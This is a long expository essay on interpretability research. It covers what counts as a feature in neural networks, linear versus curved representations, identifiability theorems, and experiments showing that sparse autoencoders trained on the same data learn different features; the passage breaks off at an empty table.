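A researcher who chooses directions as components assumes that each concept has a fixed direction, and that moving further along it means more of the concept. Concepts no longer need to line up with neurons. Refusal in language models fits this assumption fairly well, since researchers can make a model refuse requests by adding a suitable direction to its activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that such an experiment supports a claim about the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the direction is *the* refusal mechanism, or that adding it will make the model refuse new attempts to get round its rules.

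Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a small experiment in which no single direction represents a car's position, even though that position is a single number. The model learned to predict the next picture of a car in a valley from the current picture and a push to the left or right. Its activations for different positions of the car formed a curve. Moving the activations along the curve moved the predicted car smoothly up and down the hill. Moving them in a straight line between two points on the curve gave garbled pictures, and sometimes the car jumped to an unrelated place.

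Components can instead be subspaces, whose directions the network uses together. In some networks the days of the week lie in a plane, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* describes how a simple rotation turns each day into the next. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, contains a general-purpose addition module that works on circular representations of numbers, much like the circle network. But a subspace can also be too large to be informative. The plane of days includes points that don't represent any day, such as the midpoint between Monday and Thursday, which is at about (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre of the circle. Researchers can use the subspace to decide where to look, but the network may use only a curve within it.

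An SAE element is one of the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns. Using it as a component requires the same assumptions as using any direction, plus the assumption that only a few elements are active at once. The best-known success is an element in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) reports that strengthening this element made the model mention the bridge in reply to most queries, including one about how to spend ten dollars.

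Goodfire also shows how SAEs can go wrong. In one language model, words that rhyme or nearly rhyme with "-ore" lie along a curve, from perfect rhymes such as "door" to poor ones such as "wire". The SAE covered this curve with 23 elements, whose automatic labels included words beginning with "Hor", statistical correlation and the sides of triangles. Few of the labels relate to rhyme. Each describes a point on the curve, and it is hard to tell from all of them together what the curve represents. Groups of elements may work better, and a later post in the series uses them to find curves without human labels.

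### Groups of weights and nodes of circuits

All these candidates divide up activations. A group of weights is a different kind of component because it stays the same for every input. Choosing weights assumes that the network's abilities divide into pieces, each of which does its work on some inputs and not others. The rotation that turns one weekday into the next fits this well, since it takes just four weights:

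$$\begin{pmatrix} \cos(2\pi/7) & -\sin(2\pi/7) \\ \sin(2\pi/7) & \cos(2\pi/7) \end{pmatrix}.$$

However, no group of weights could represent the fact that the current input is Thursday, because the weights are the same when the input is Friday.

A node of a circuit is a unit considered together with its connections and the task they carry out. Neuron B in the toy circuit from the first section is an example. This way of describing a unit assumes that its role in one task tells us what it is. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith gives an example where this assumption fails. He studied how small language models handle relative clauses and found SAE elements that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Across the whole dataset, many of them looked more specific. Their role in the circuit was clear, but it wasn't a good general description of what activated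 them.

One kind of component is therefore unlikely to be best throughout the network. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts that researchers will use subspaces for the running total of activations that passes between layers, and groups of weights for attention. He thinks the layers of neurons are already fairly easy to work with. If he is right, Goodfire's claims that neurons are clean and that representations are curved don't conflict, because they concern different parts of the network.

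### Three definitions of a feature

The word "feature" should refer to the components that matter, but people also use it for the properties that components stand for. Under one common definition, a feature is a property of the input that people can recognise. Whether a feature exists then depends on whether it can be conveyed to people. The cosine in the circle network would be a feature for an engineer but not for a child, although the network is the same. The definition also rules out alien features, which people can't recognise, and Olah objected to it for this reason. Under this definition, "All of this network's features can be conveyed to people" would be true of every network, and no experiment could count against it.

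Another definition of a feature is a unit that can't be divided further. Engels and colleagues made this precise in a 2024 paper on circular features, which Goodfire cites. Roughly, a group of activations is reducible if we can rotate and shift its axes so that it splits into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Otherwise, it is an irreducible feature.

The circle of weekdays passes this test, so it is one feature with two dimensions. Suppose all seven days are equally common. If the two coordinates were independent, every value of one would occur with every value of the other, so the days would form a grid. Seven is prime, so the grid could only be a single row, but no line passes through all seven points on a circle. If instead the two coordinates were never active together, every day would lie on one of two crossing lines. A line meets a circle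 at two points at most, so two lines could cover only four of the seven days.

This definition doesn't mention people, but it depends on the data. If colour and shape vary independently, they are two features. If every red object in the data is square, the same activations may not divide into separate colour and shape features. The definition also doesn't require the network to use the feature.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Toy Models of Superposition* that features are the properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This definition allows alien features and excludes the random blend of directions from the first section, because training wouldn't reliably produce a neuron for it. But applying the definition to a real network requires knowing what a larger network would do. Smith objects that the definition only makes sense if large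 networks do give single units to single properties, which is part of what needs to be shown. A very large network might also memorise, using a separate neuron for each day of the week, although the computation in a smaller network used only the circle.

| Definition | Weekday circle | Property no person could grasp | "Red square", when colour and shape vary independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can recognise it | Yes, for people who know what it is | No, by definition | Yes |
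| It cannot be divided further | Yes, as a pair of activations | Possibly | No, it splits into colour and shape |
| A large enough network would give it a neuron | Unclear | Possibly | Only if memorising combinations helped |

Joshi and colleagues more cautiously call any subspace a feature and treat whether it is meaningful as an empirical question. This makes the word much less informative, since even a random blend qualifies, but it is the safest starting point for asking whether components exist. Experiments must then show both that a network uses a subspace and that people can understand it.

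### The linear representation hypothesis and its counterexamples

The linear representation hypothesis limits the form that features can take. Let $\mathbf{x}(s)$ be the activations for an input $s$, and let $a_j(s)$ be the strength of variable $j$, such as how positive a sentence is. The hypothesis is that each variable has a fixed direction $\mathbf{f}_j$, with

$$\mathbf{x}(s) = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{j} a_j(s)\,\mathbf{f}_j + \mathbf{r}(s),$$

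where $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant and $\mathbf{r}(s)$ is whatever the directions leave out. The weak version is that many of the variables a network uses fit this equation. The strong version is that all of them do, so that $\mathbf{r}(s)$ contains nothing that later computation uses.

Circular features, such as the day of the week, are counterexamples to the strong version. Weekdays form a cycle, not a scale from less to more, so the strength of a single direction can't represent them. Treating the cosine and sine as separate variables doesn't solve this, because the circle is one feature that cannot be divided, and neither variable is a feature by itself. It's better to replace each direction with a subspace, so that $a_j(s)\mathbf{f}_j$ becomes $F_j\mathbf{z}_j(s)$, where the columns of $F_j$ are directions and $\mathbf{z}_j(s)$ is a short list of numbers. The circle fits this broader hypothesis,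 with two columns and $\mathbf{z} = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$.

"Onion" representations, so called because they are decoded one layer at a time, are a problem even for the broader version. In 2024 Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat what they had read. The smallest networks used the same directions for every position in the sequence and distinguished the positions by magnitude. In an invented example with two letters, A adds to the first activation and B to the second. The first letter in the sequence adds 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01, so ABB gives (1, 0.11). The first activation is larger, which shows that the first letter was A. Subtracting 1 from it leaves (0, 0.11), and repeating the process at the next scale gives the second letter, then the third.

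The second letter has no subspace of its own here. The two activations always add up to 1.11, so only their difference varies. The difference is close to 1.1 or −0.9 when the second letter is A, and close to 0.9 or −1.1 when it is B. The values for A and B alternate, so no cutoff along any direction can separate them.

By 2026 there was considerable evidence against the strong version. Goodfire calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable", citing circles for days, months and numbers, curves for historical years and the position of characters in a line of text, and surfaces for colours. Goodfire has based much of its research on this view, but the examples come from many groups. The onion result shows that training can produce a non-linear code, but not that this is common, because it comes from small networks on an artificial task and the larger networks in the same study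 had linear representations. None of this contradicts the weak version, which SAEs and steering experiments support quite well.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Smith uses "strong feature hypothesis" for the combination of the strong linear hypothesis with the assumption that each direction has one meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both were true, a long enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network. He argues against this on four grounds:

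1. Evidence that networks store many variables as directions doesn't show that they store every variable that way.
2. A variable can have its own direction without having a meaning that people can state in terms of inputs and outputs.
3. The world doesn't come divided into a fixed stock of simple concepts for the directions to match.
4. A network can know something without any variable that stands for it.

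The first point is hard to dispute, and the circles and onions strengthen it. Smith supports the second with an imagined network that repeats an internal step and counts the repetitions. The counter would be a simple variable, but we would learn very little about it from the texts that activate it. One could reply that an engineer who knew the circuit could explain the counter in a sentence. This is a good defense of interpretability, but it doesn't help a catalogue that labels each direction from the inputs that activate it.

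Smith's third point is about how finely to divide concepts. "Dog" could be one concept, or a compound of many breeds. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes with six directions. An SAE with more latents than it needs could learn nine directions, one for each combination, which would give a worse idea of how the model works. Leo Gao has pointed out that, in the extreme case, an SAE could learn one direction for every example in its data. The definition by indivisibility offers a partial answer, since it favours separate features for colour and shape when they vary independently, but ordinary concepts are rarely that independent.

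The fourth point, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can't rely on representations alone. A chess player may consult an internal picture of the board, but something must then use that picture to choose a move. If this always required another representation, the process would never end. At some stage the player just has dispositions, such as moving knights correctly, with no internal statement of the rule. Smith also discusses AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through future moves. If it prefers one move because a search 200 moves deep gave a better expected result, the reason may not be written down anywhere in the system.

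This argument works against catalogues of activations, but less clearly against components in general. The weights might encode the rule for knights, just as the four weights of a rotation encode the rule for the next weekday. The AlphaZero case is also less troubling than it seems, because its search produces values for individual positions that a researcher could inspect. A complete explanation would still need to describe how the parts interact, not just label them.

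Cammarata's audit is the closest thing to an empirical reply. If 90% of neuron poles have one main function, a catalogue would cover more than Smith's argument might suggest. But Nanda's example of pointed objects and socks shows why a catalogue of main functions could still be incomplete. Smith accepts that SAEs are useful and that many interesting things have their own directions. He objects only to plans that need a complete catalogue, such as the proposal in *Toy Models of Superposition* to list all of a model's features and check that each is safe. Showing that a model has no worrying features requires much stronger assumptions than finding one.

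### Harding's conditions and the problem of misrepresentation

Harding proposes three conditions for deciding whether a component represents something: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. The cat-and-car neuron is a hard test of these conditions because people disagree about what it represents.

Suppose we show the model 200 images, of which 40 are cat faces, 40 are car fronts, 20 are other pointed things such as flames and the corners of pool tables, and 100 are round. For simplicity, let the neuron be active for every pointed image and no round one. Learning that it is active raises the probability that an image shows a cat from 20% to 40%, a cat or car from 40% to 80%, and a V shape from 50% to 100%. So the neuron carries information about all three.

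The use condition doesn't determine what the neuron represents either. If forcing the neuron on for a picture of a snail raises the model's scores for "cat" and "car", then later layers use the neuron. But they could be using it as a detector of cats and cars or of V shapes, which are good evidence for both. Removing information has a similar weakness. Williams and colleagues report Harding's argument that Iterative Null Space Projection, which repeatedly trains a probe and erases the direction it finds, can't distinguish the proposed content from a confounding one. In this example, erasing information about V shapes would also erase much of the information about cats and cars.

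What we say the neuron represents determines which activations count as mistakes. Activating for a pool table is correct if the neuron represents V shapes, but a mistake if it represents cats and cars. If it represents only cats, its activations for cars are mistakes too. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised his essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. The V-shape description and the cats-and-cars description may both be useful.

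Purely informational accounts have trouble explaining mistakes because information is greatest for the label that allows none. Under the label "whatever activates this neuron", for example, the neuron could never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If a cow on a dark night makes someone think "horse", an informational theory seems to imply that the thought means "horse, or cow on a dark night", in which case the person wasn't mistaken. Requiring a thought to be caused by what it represents doesn't help, since the cow did cause the thought. The problem also affects counts of polysemantic neurons, because a neuron that seems to have two meanings might have one meaning and sometimes activate by mistake.

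One solution is to appeal to function. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that a heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood is why hearts survived natural selection. A heart that stops still has this function but fails to perform it. Similarly, a neuron might represent whatever training shaped it to detect, even when it responds to something else. This gives a standard for when the neuron is mistaken, but training may not determine a single function. If the training images contained no pool tables, detecting V shapes and detecting cats and cars would have reduced the training error equally. Training also adjusts all the neurons together, so others may have learned to correct this one's mistakes, and it may have no separate function. Language models add another difficulty because they are trained to predict text. When a model continues a text by someone who believes that the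 Earth is flat, activations that treat the Earth as flat may be doing what training shaped them to do.

Other philosophers look for structural similarities between activations and the world. These narrow down what an activation could represent, but structure alone can leave several possibilities, such as the six consistent readings of the weekday circle. The most practical approach is to say which standard of error a claim uses. If the standard is the image's correct label, and the neuron's response to a pool table makes the model answer "cat", anyone can check that the model made a mistake. People need such a standard to claim that a network is wrong about something, but not to predict its behaviour, which may be why some philosophers reject the misrepresentation condition.

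### Realism and useful fictions

A realist about features thinks they exist in the network whether or not anyone describes them. An alternative is to treat them as useful fictions, which help people predict and control a network even if nothing inside it matches the description. This view again follows Dennett's work. We can predict a pocket calculator's output by supposing that it represents numbers and adds them, whatever its circuits do. Smith suggests that the same may be true of goals and deception, since a system might reliably act as if it had a goal without representing that goal anywhere.

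Usefulness is too weak a test of whether a component exists. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs edited a model's behaviour about as well as fully trained ones, yet their directions may not have been real components. The circle network and the table of sums suggest a stronger test, which is whether a description also predicts the effects of changes inside the model. "It turns a hand around a clock" correctly predicts all 49 answers from both networks. If we overwrite the circle network's activations with a point halfway between 1 and 2, a state that no input produces, the description also correctly predicts a tie, with both candidates scoring 0.901. The table has no activations to turn, so the description is true only of the circle network, though it is still useful for predicting the table's answers. Goodfire's experiment with the car in the valley is a real example, because the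 curved string correctly predicted the effects of such changes.

Realists can accept more than one correct decomposition. Williams and colleagues note that researchers often treat it as a problem when an SAE divides a concept more or less finely depending on its settings, and argue that this is a problem only if a unique answer exists. Realists can also accept that we may be unable to find some components. Joshi and colleagues compare a magnetised iron filing with an ordinary one that looks and weighs the same, so that only a magnet reveals the difference. They use the example to show that what people can discover depends on the interactions available to them, but it also helps the realist, because the filing was magnetised before anyone tested it.

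## Whether activations determine a unique set of components

Several lists of components might fit a network's recorded activations equally well. A list is identifiable if the data and some stated assumptions leave only one possible answer, apart from harmless changes such as putting the same directions in a different order. Joshi and colleagues stress that identifiability is about what structure researchers can recover, not about what entities exist. But the two are connected, because anyone who claims that a network contains a particular list of features needs a reason to prefer it to the other lists that fit.

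### A rotation that no data can detect

Suppose that two hidden variables, called sources, determine a pair of activations. The sources $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent standard Gaussians, which means that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives another pair:

$$u = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{s_2 - s_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The probability density of the original pair is

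$$p(s_1, s_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the sum of the squares, and rotation leaves that sum alone. For example, the sources (1.2, −0.4) become (0.566, −1.131), and the squares add up to 1.6 both times. So $u$ and $v$ are independent standard Gaussians too. If $s_1$ is how formal a text is and $s_2$ is how cheerful it is, $u$ is an odd blend of the two, but a billion samples would give no reason to prefer one pair to the other, or to a pair at any other angle.

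Sparsity distinguishes the original axes from the rotated ones. Suppose each source is 0 with probability 0.9, and otherwise 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both sources are 0 in 81% of samples, exactly one is active in 18%, and both are active in 1%. On the original axes, a sample has an average of 0.18 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.20 non-zero values. On the rotated axes, a sample with one active source, such as (1, 0), becomes (0.71, −0.71) and has two non-zero values, so the average rises to 0.37. The usual SAE penalty, which sums the absolute values of the strengths, rises from 0.20 to 0.27 on average. The rotated pair is also no longer independent. Each of $u$ and $v$ is 0 in 81.5% of samples, so if they were independent, both would be 0 in 66% of samples, but both are 0 in 81%.

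This is the best theoretical argument for sparse autoencoders. It relies on the activations being a linear mixture of sources that are usually silent.

A network's computation can single out components that its activations don't identify. Suppose the sources are Gaussian and a neuron in the next layer outputs $s_1$ when $s_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The neuron's output depends specifically on $s_1$, even though the activations alone don't single it out. If everything after this layer instead used only $s_1^2 + s_2^2$, no pair of axes would be special, and the only component would be the plane itself. So when activations fail to identify a list of components, researchers may need other evidence, or the division they are looking for may not exist in the network.

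### Two impossibility theorems

Joshi and colleagues cite theorems by Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019) to argue that recovering hidden variables from unlabelled data requires additional structure.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen studied non-linear independent component analysis, in which independent sources pass through an unknown non-linear function. Finding independent variables in the data does not guarantee that they are the sources, because independent variables can always be constructed in infinitely many ways. For instance, suppose two sources, $s_1$ and $s_2$, are each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. One new variable is their total, and the other is the position of $s_1$ within the range of values it could take given that total. If $s_1$ is 0.3 and $s_2$ is 0.5, the total is 0.8, so $s_1$ could have been anything from 0 to 0.8, and its position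 in that range is 0.375. Every position is equally likely whatever the total is, so the two new variables are independent, even though each depends on both sources.

Locatello and colleagues made a similar point about unsupervised disentanglement, which aims to train a network so that each output tracks one factor behind the data. For two or more independent sources with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations mix every source into every new variable without changing the distribution. The data therefore can't determine which version a method has found. The theorem also covers sources that are usually close to zero, so sparsity alone isn't enough to identify the sources when the mixing can take any form.

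Neither theorem rules out recovering the real variables when researchers can make assumptions about the mixing or have more than samples to work with. Researchers studying a trained network usually also have its weights and can change its activations. The theorems do undermine the inference that variables must be the real ones because they are tidy.

### From trained classifiers to sparse features

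Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, combine two more encouraging theorems into an argument that researchers can recover interpretable features from activations. It has three steps:

1. A network trained to classify represents the hidden variables behind its data up to a linear map.
2. If those variables are sparse, sparse coding can undo the linear map.
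3. Since nobody knows the true variables, a measure of interpretability can check whether the recovery worked.

The first step comes from Reizinger, Bizeul and Juhos (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*. Let $z$ be the hidden variables, $g$ the process that turns them into data, and $f$ the part of the network that turns data into activations. A linear classifier reads those activations, and training minimises cross-entropy, a standard loss that is low when the network gives high probability to the right label. Under their assumptions about $g$, if the network reaches the lowest possible loss, then

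$$f(g(z)) = A z$$

for some matrix $A$. This is a surprising theorem, since $f$ and $g$ can both be highly non-linear and the labels never mention $z$. Reizinger and colleagues confirmed it on simulated data that met their assumptions and on DisLib, a benchmark for disentanglement. On networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they showed only that linear probes could decode stand-ins for the hidden variables, which is weaker evidence.

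However, $A$ is unknown and could be the 45-degree rotation. The theorem reduces the problem from an arbitrary non-linear mixture to a linear one, where sparsity can help.

For the second step, suppose first that the feature directions are known and form the columns of a matrix $D$. If two lists of strengths $z$ and $z'$ give the same activations, then $D(z - z') = 0$. If each list has at most $K$ non-zero entries, their difference has at most $2K$. So if every set of $2K$ directions is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others, the two lists must be the same.

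The earlier example of three features in two neurons, with directions 120 degrees apart, satisfies this condition for $K = 1$ because no two of the directions lie on one line. The condition fails for $K = 2$, where the activations (0.5, 0.87) could come from the first two features, each at strength 1, or from the third at strength −1.

In practice the directions are also unknown and have to be inferred from the samples. Samples in which only features A and B are active lie in one plane, and those in which only A and C are active lie in another. The two planes intersect along the direction of A. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2015 theorem by Hillar and Sommer which implies that, under suitable conditions, sparse coding recovers the features up to reordering and rescaling. If A never appeared without B, the samples would determine the plane but neither direction in it.

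### How well the assumptions fit language models

A language model is trained with cross-entropy loss to choose the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a fixed list, so it is the general kind of classifier that the theorem covers. But the theorem describes only the inputs to the final linear classifier, and researchers often train SAEs on middle layers. The theorem also assumes that the model has reached the lowest possible loss, which nobody can show for a real model.

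A more serious problem is that the first two steps make different assumptions. The theorem about classifiers assumes that there are exactly as many hidden variables as activations and that most of these variables are non-zero at once. The sparse-coding theorem is useful because it allows many more features than activations, with few of them active at once. The output of the first step therefore doesn't meet the assumptions of the second. Klindt and colleagues treat this mismatch as an open question, and until someone resolves it, only a plausible analogy connects the two theorems.

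Klindt and colleagues also offer some direct evidence that image models add concepts together. The activations for a picture of an elephant plus those for a picture of a pink ball come close to the activations for a picture of both. Across ten examples, the match was much closer than in a baseline comparison, and no such match appeared in the raw pixels. But they point out that "blue" plus "triangle" plus "red" plus "square" gives the same sum for a blue triangle with a red square as for a blue square with a red triangle. Any network that can tell those pictures apart must represent something besides the sum. The curved features discussed in the previous section raise a related difficulty, and Klindt and colleagues accept that linearity may hold only approximately for variables, such as an object's pose, that don't fit on a straight line.

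The assumption of sparsity is hard to check. Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics behind the second step, says that a layer with $M$ activations can hold $N$ features with $K$ active at a time, and still allow recovery with high probability, if $M$ exceeds roughly

$$K \log\frac{N}{K},$$

times a constant. Take the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 elements for 2,304 activations. With 160 elements active and the constant set to 1, the formula gives about 980, which is comfortably below 2,304. But the researchers chose 73,728 and 160 themselves. Nobody knows the true $N$ and $K$ of a language model, or whether it has any. Incidentally, the same formula gives 101.5 for their artificial data, which had 100 activations, so the test that only one of the four SAE designs passed was probably quite a hard one.

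The third step seems to me structurally the weakest part of the argument, because it assumes that true features are more interpretable than mixtures of them. Under that assumption, we could test whether features exist by checking whether people can understand them. But even directions from partly random SAEs can be given good labels, so some lists of features would pass this test when they should fail.

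### Theorems about SAEs

An SAE might not recover sparse features even where they are recoverable in principle. Its encoder estimates the features' strengths in a single step, by multiplying the activations by a matrix and discarding small results. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof by O'Neill and colleagues that this encoder is too simple to achieve the best possible recovery.

Several newer theorems give conditions under which SAEs succeed. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls its result for the general case disappointing, but proves that recovery is optimal and unique as sparsity becomes so extreme that two features are almost never active at once, provided the SAE has enough elements. Typical SAEs for language models have dozens of features active at a time, so it is unclear how far this result applies to them.

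*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a more general theorem. It allows more features than activations and doesn't require researchers to know how many features there are. Its conditions include a limit on how many features can be active in a sample and a requirement that the features be nearly perpendicular. The theorem identifies the smallest set of features that fits, but larger sets may fit as well.

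Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, define the goal by comparing SAEs with each other rather than with true features. An SAE design is nearly identifiable if any two SAEs of that design, trained separately on unlimited data, end up with almost the same directions and strengths, apart from order and sign. They call this a "bare minimum", because a method that gives a different answer each time can't be reliably finding the truth.

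They prove that agreement on the directions isn't enough. Some dictionaries (lists of directions) allow two encoders to reconstruct the data equally well while activating different elements, much as the three directions in two neurons did. To exclude such cases, they require the directions to be well separated:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert D z \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 .$$

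The condition is that translating strengths into activations should roughly preserve length, with $\delta$ measuring the worst distortion. For the three directions 120 degrees apart, any two together give $\delta = 0.5$. All three at equal strength cancel to zero, which gives $\delta = 1$ and makes the condition useless. Checking every combination is infeasible for thousands of directions, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for combinations formed by merging the active elements of two real samples. If it holds and the samples are varied enough, two SAEs must agree increasingly closely as their reconstruction errors shrink to zero.

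The "varied enough" condition is strict because it requires, for every feature, pairs of samples that share only that feature. The features "the word 'lion'" and "starts with the letter L" violate it, since any two samples that share the first also share the second. Human concepts often form such hierarchies, and if a model's features do too, the theorem doesn't apply.

### Training the same SAE twice

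If the activations and the training objective determined one list of features, SAEs trained on the same activations would learn the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 elements each on the sixth layer of neurons, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The SAEs differed only in their seed, the number that determines the random starting weights.

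They then paired the elements of the two SAEs to maximize their average similarity, once using the directions that determine when each element is active and once using the directions that each element adds to the reconstruction. An element counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Only 42% of the elements were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 elements on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

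A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Matches at this level aren't coincidences, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude. The similarities also fell into two clusters, one high and one low, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact threshold.

This is strong evidence that no single SAE gives the one correct list of a network's features, and Paulo and Belrose conclude that we should see an SAE as a useful way of dividing up the activations. It is much weaker evidence that no such list exists. Perhaps the network has more features than an SAE has elements, and each run finds a different selection of them. Many unshared elements did have clear descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. But if having too few elements were the main problem, larger SAEs should agree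 more, and they agreed less. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the elements in each appeared in none of the others.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 elements each on a middle layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each element of one SAE had a close match in the others. About 52% of the elements were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training helped at first, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

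The unstable elements were active less than half as often as the stable ones. Deleting them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less, even when the researchers deleted four times as many to compensate. Their automatically generated descriptions were more likely to mention punctuation and fragments of words.

Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable elements are different choices of axes within the same subspace, as in the Gaussian example. They built artificial data with 32 activations and 100 features, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost perfectly every time. The 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs found something close to the plane. If real networks are like this, the subspace containing the unstable directions may be a component, even though the directions themselves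 aren't.

I find this explanation plausible, but the evidence from GPT-2 is less clear than in the artificial case. The unstable elements spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Reproducing a subspace that large is less impressive than reproducing a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they haven't shown that every unstable element arises this way.

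Stability also depends heavily on how many elements an SAE allows to be active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of elements were stable with a limit of 64, about 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. A network's features can't depend on a limit the researcher chooses, so this variation comes from the SAE. Statistics from a single run predicted fairly well which elements would reappear, ranking a stable element above an unstable one about 87% of the time. This is useful to anyone who can't train dozens of SAEs.

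Stability also doesn't establish that the components exist. A method that always returned the individual neurons would be perfectly stable. Older SAEs, which penalize strengths instead of fixing the number of active elements, are a less trivial example. In tests by Gerasimov and colleagues, 81% of the older SAEs' elements were stable, but these SAEs captured 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% at similar sparsity for the newer TopK design, which keeps only the $k$ largest strengths.

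### Changing the size of the SAE

Researchers also have to choose how many elements an SAE has. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether larger SAEs approach a canonical list, meaning a unique and complete list of elements that can't be divided further. They trained eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 elements on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and moved elements from larger SAEs into smaller ones.

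The smaller SAEs were incomplete. Many elements from a larger SAE improved a smaller one's reconstruction when added to it, because they carried information it had missed. For example, the SAE with 1,536 elements had 657 with no close match in the SAE with 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE was considerably worse at reconstructing activations where that phrase occurred. Many other elements made the reconstruction worse when added, because they mostly repeated something already there, and the researchers could swap them for their counterparts.

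The larger SAEs had a different fault, which was that their directions could be partly broken down into other directions. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with 2,304 elements, on the 49,152 directions of one SAE, to approximate each direction as a sum of about four of the second SAE's elements. An element for Albert Einstein split into several, including ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. The sums accounted for 55% of the variation in the directions. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original element from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

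The sparsity penalty can lead an SAE to learn a combination of features as a single element. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions of length 1, each active at strength 1. Using both directions gives a penalty of 2. A single "blue square" element of length 1 needs a strength of only $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41, so an SAE with spare elements lowers its penalty by learning the combination. Sparsity identified the true axes in the Gaussian example, but here it favours the wrong answer. The uniqueness theorems avoid this problem by fixing the number of features or requiring the smallest set that fits, neither of which an ordinary SAE does.

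Networks may still have indivisible features. In the blue square example, they exist by construction and a large SAE misses them. The experiments also covered only two language models and no very large SAEs. The second SAE left 45% of the variation unexplained, so many elements may not break up neatly. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and they advise trying several SAE sizes and using whichever suits the task.

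### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues used random networks to test whether SAE elements reflect anything learned in training. They worked with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced all the weights with random numbers of similar size, and in others they kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the input). They also used the models as they were before the first training step. In a control, every token received new random numbers each time it appeared, so the input contained no consistent information about the text.

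The scores for random networks came close to those for trained networks mainly in the larger models. In the control, the scores fell to around chance, which supports the view that the elements of random networks depend on regularities in the text.

Part of the explanation is that a random layer can preserve sparse structure already in its input. If the input is a sparse sum $x = Dz$ and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix $W$, then $Wx = (WD)z$. The output is a sum of the columns of $WD$ instead of $D$, with the same sparse coefficients $z$. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make activations look sparser than their inputs, and they leave open which effect matters more.

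An SAE may therefore correctly describe structure in a random network's activations that the network hasn't learned to use, and a researcher couldn't tell this from the scores alone. This is a serious problem for the scores but a much smaller one for the claim that trained networks have features. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. They report that elements in later layers of trained models respond to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if the network were building more abstract concepts, while those in random models mostly keep responding to one token or a few. They also cite work on chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

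Gerasimov and colleagues later showed that reproducibility can distinguish a trained model from a random one even when description scores can't. When they trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable elements fell sharply, but the descriptions could still score highly. This is slightly surprising, because if random layers passed on the sparse structure of text, one might expect every SAE to find the same structure. Still, the stable elements in the trained GPT-2 seem to depend on something the model learned. This is probably the best evidence from these tests that at least some SAE elements correspond to real components, although it doesn't show that the model uses them in the way their labels suggest.

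### Attempts to make the answer unique

Nelson and colleagues used their theory to redesign the SAE. They first allowed negative strengths, so that one element could cover two opposite directions, and then added a penalty for poorly separated directions. Finally, they replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its output five times. The table shows how closely the active elements matched between pairs of SAEs with different seeds, where 1 is a perfect match.

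| SAE design | Agreement on artificial data | Agreement on Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error on Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
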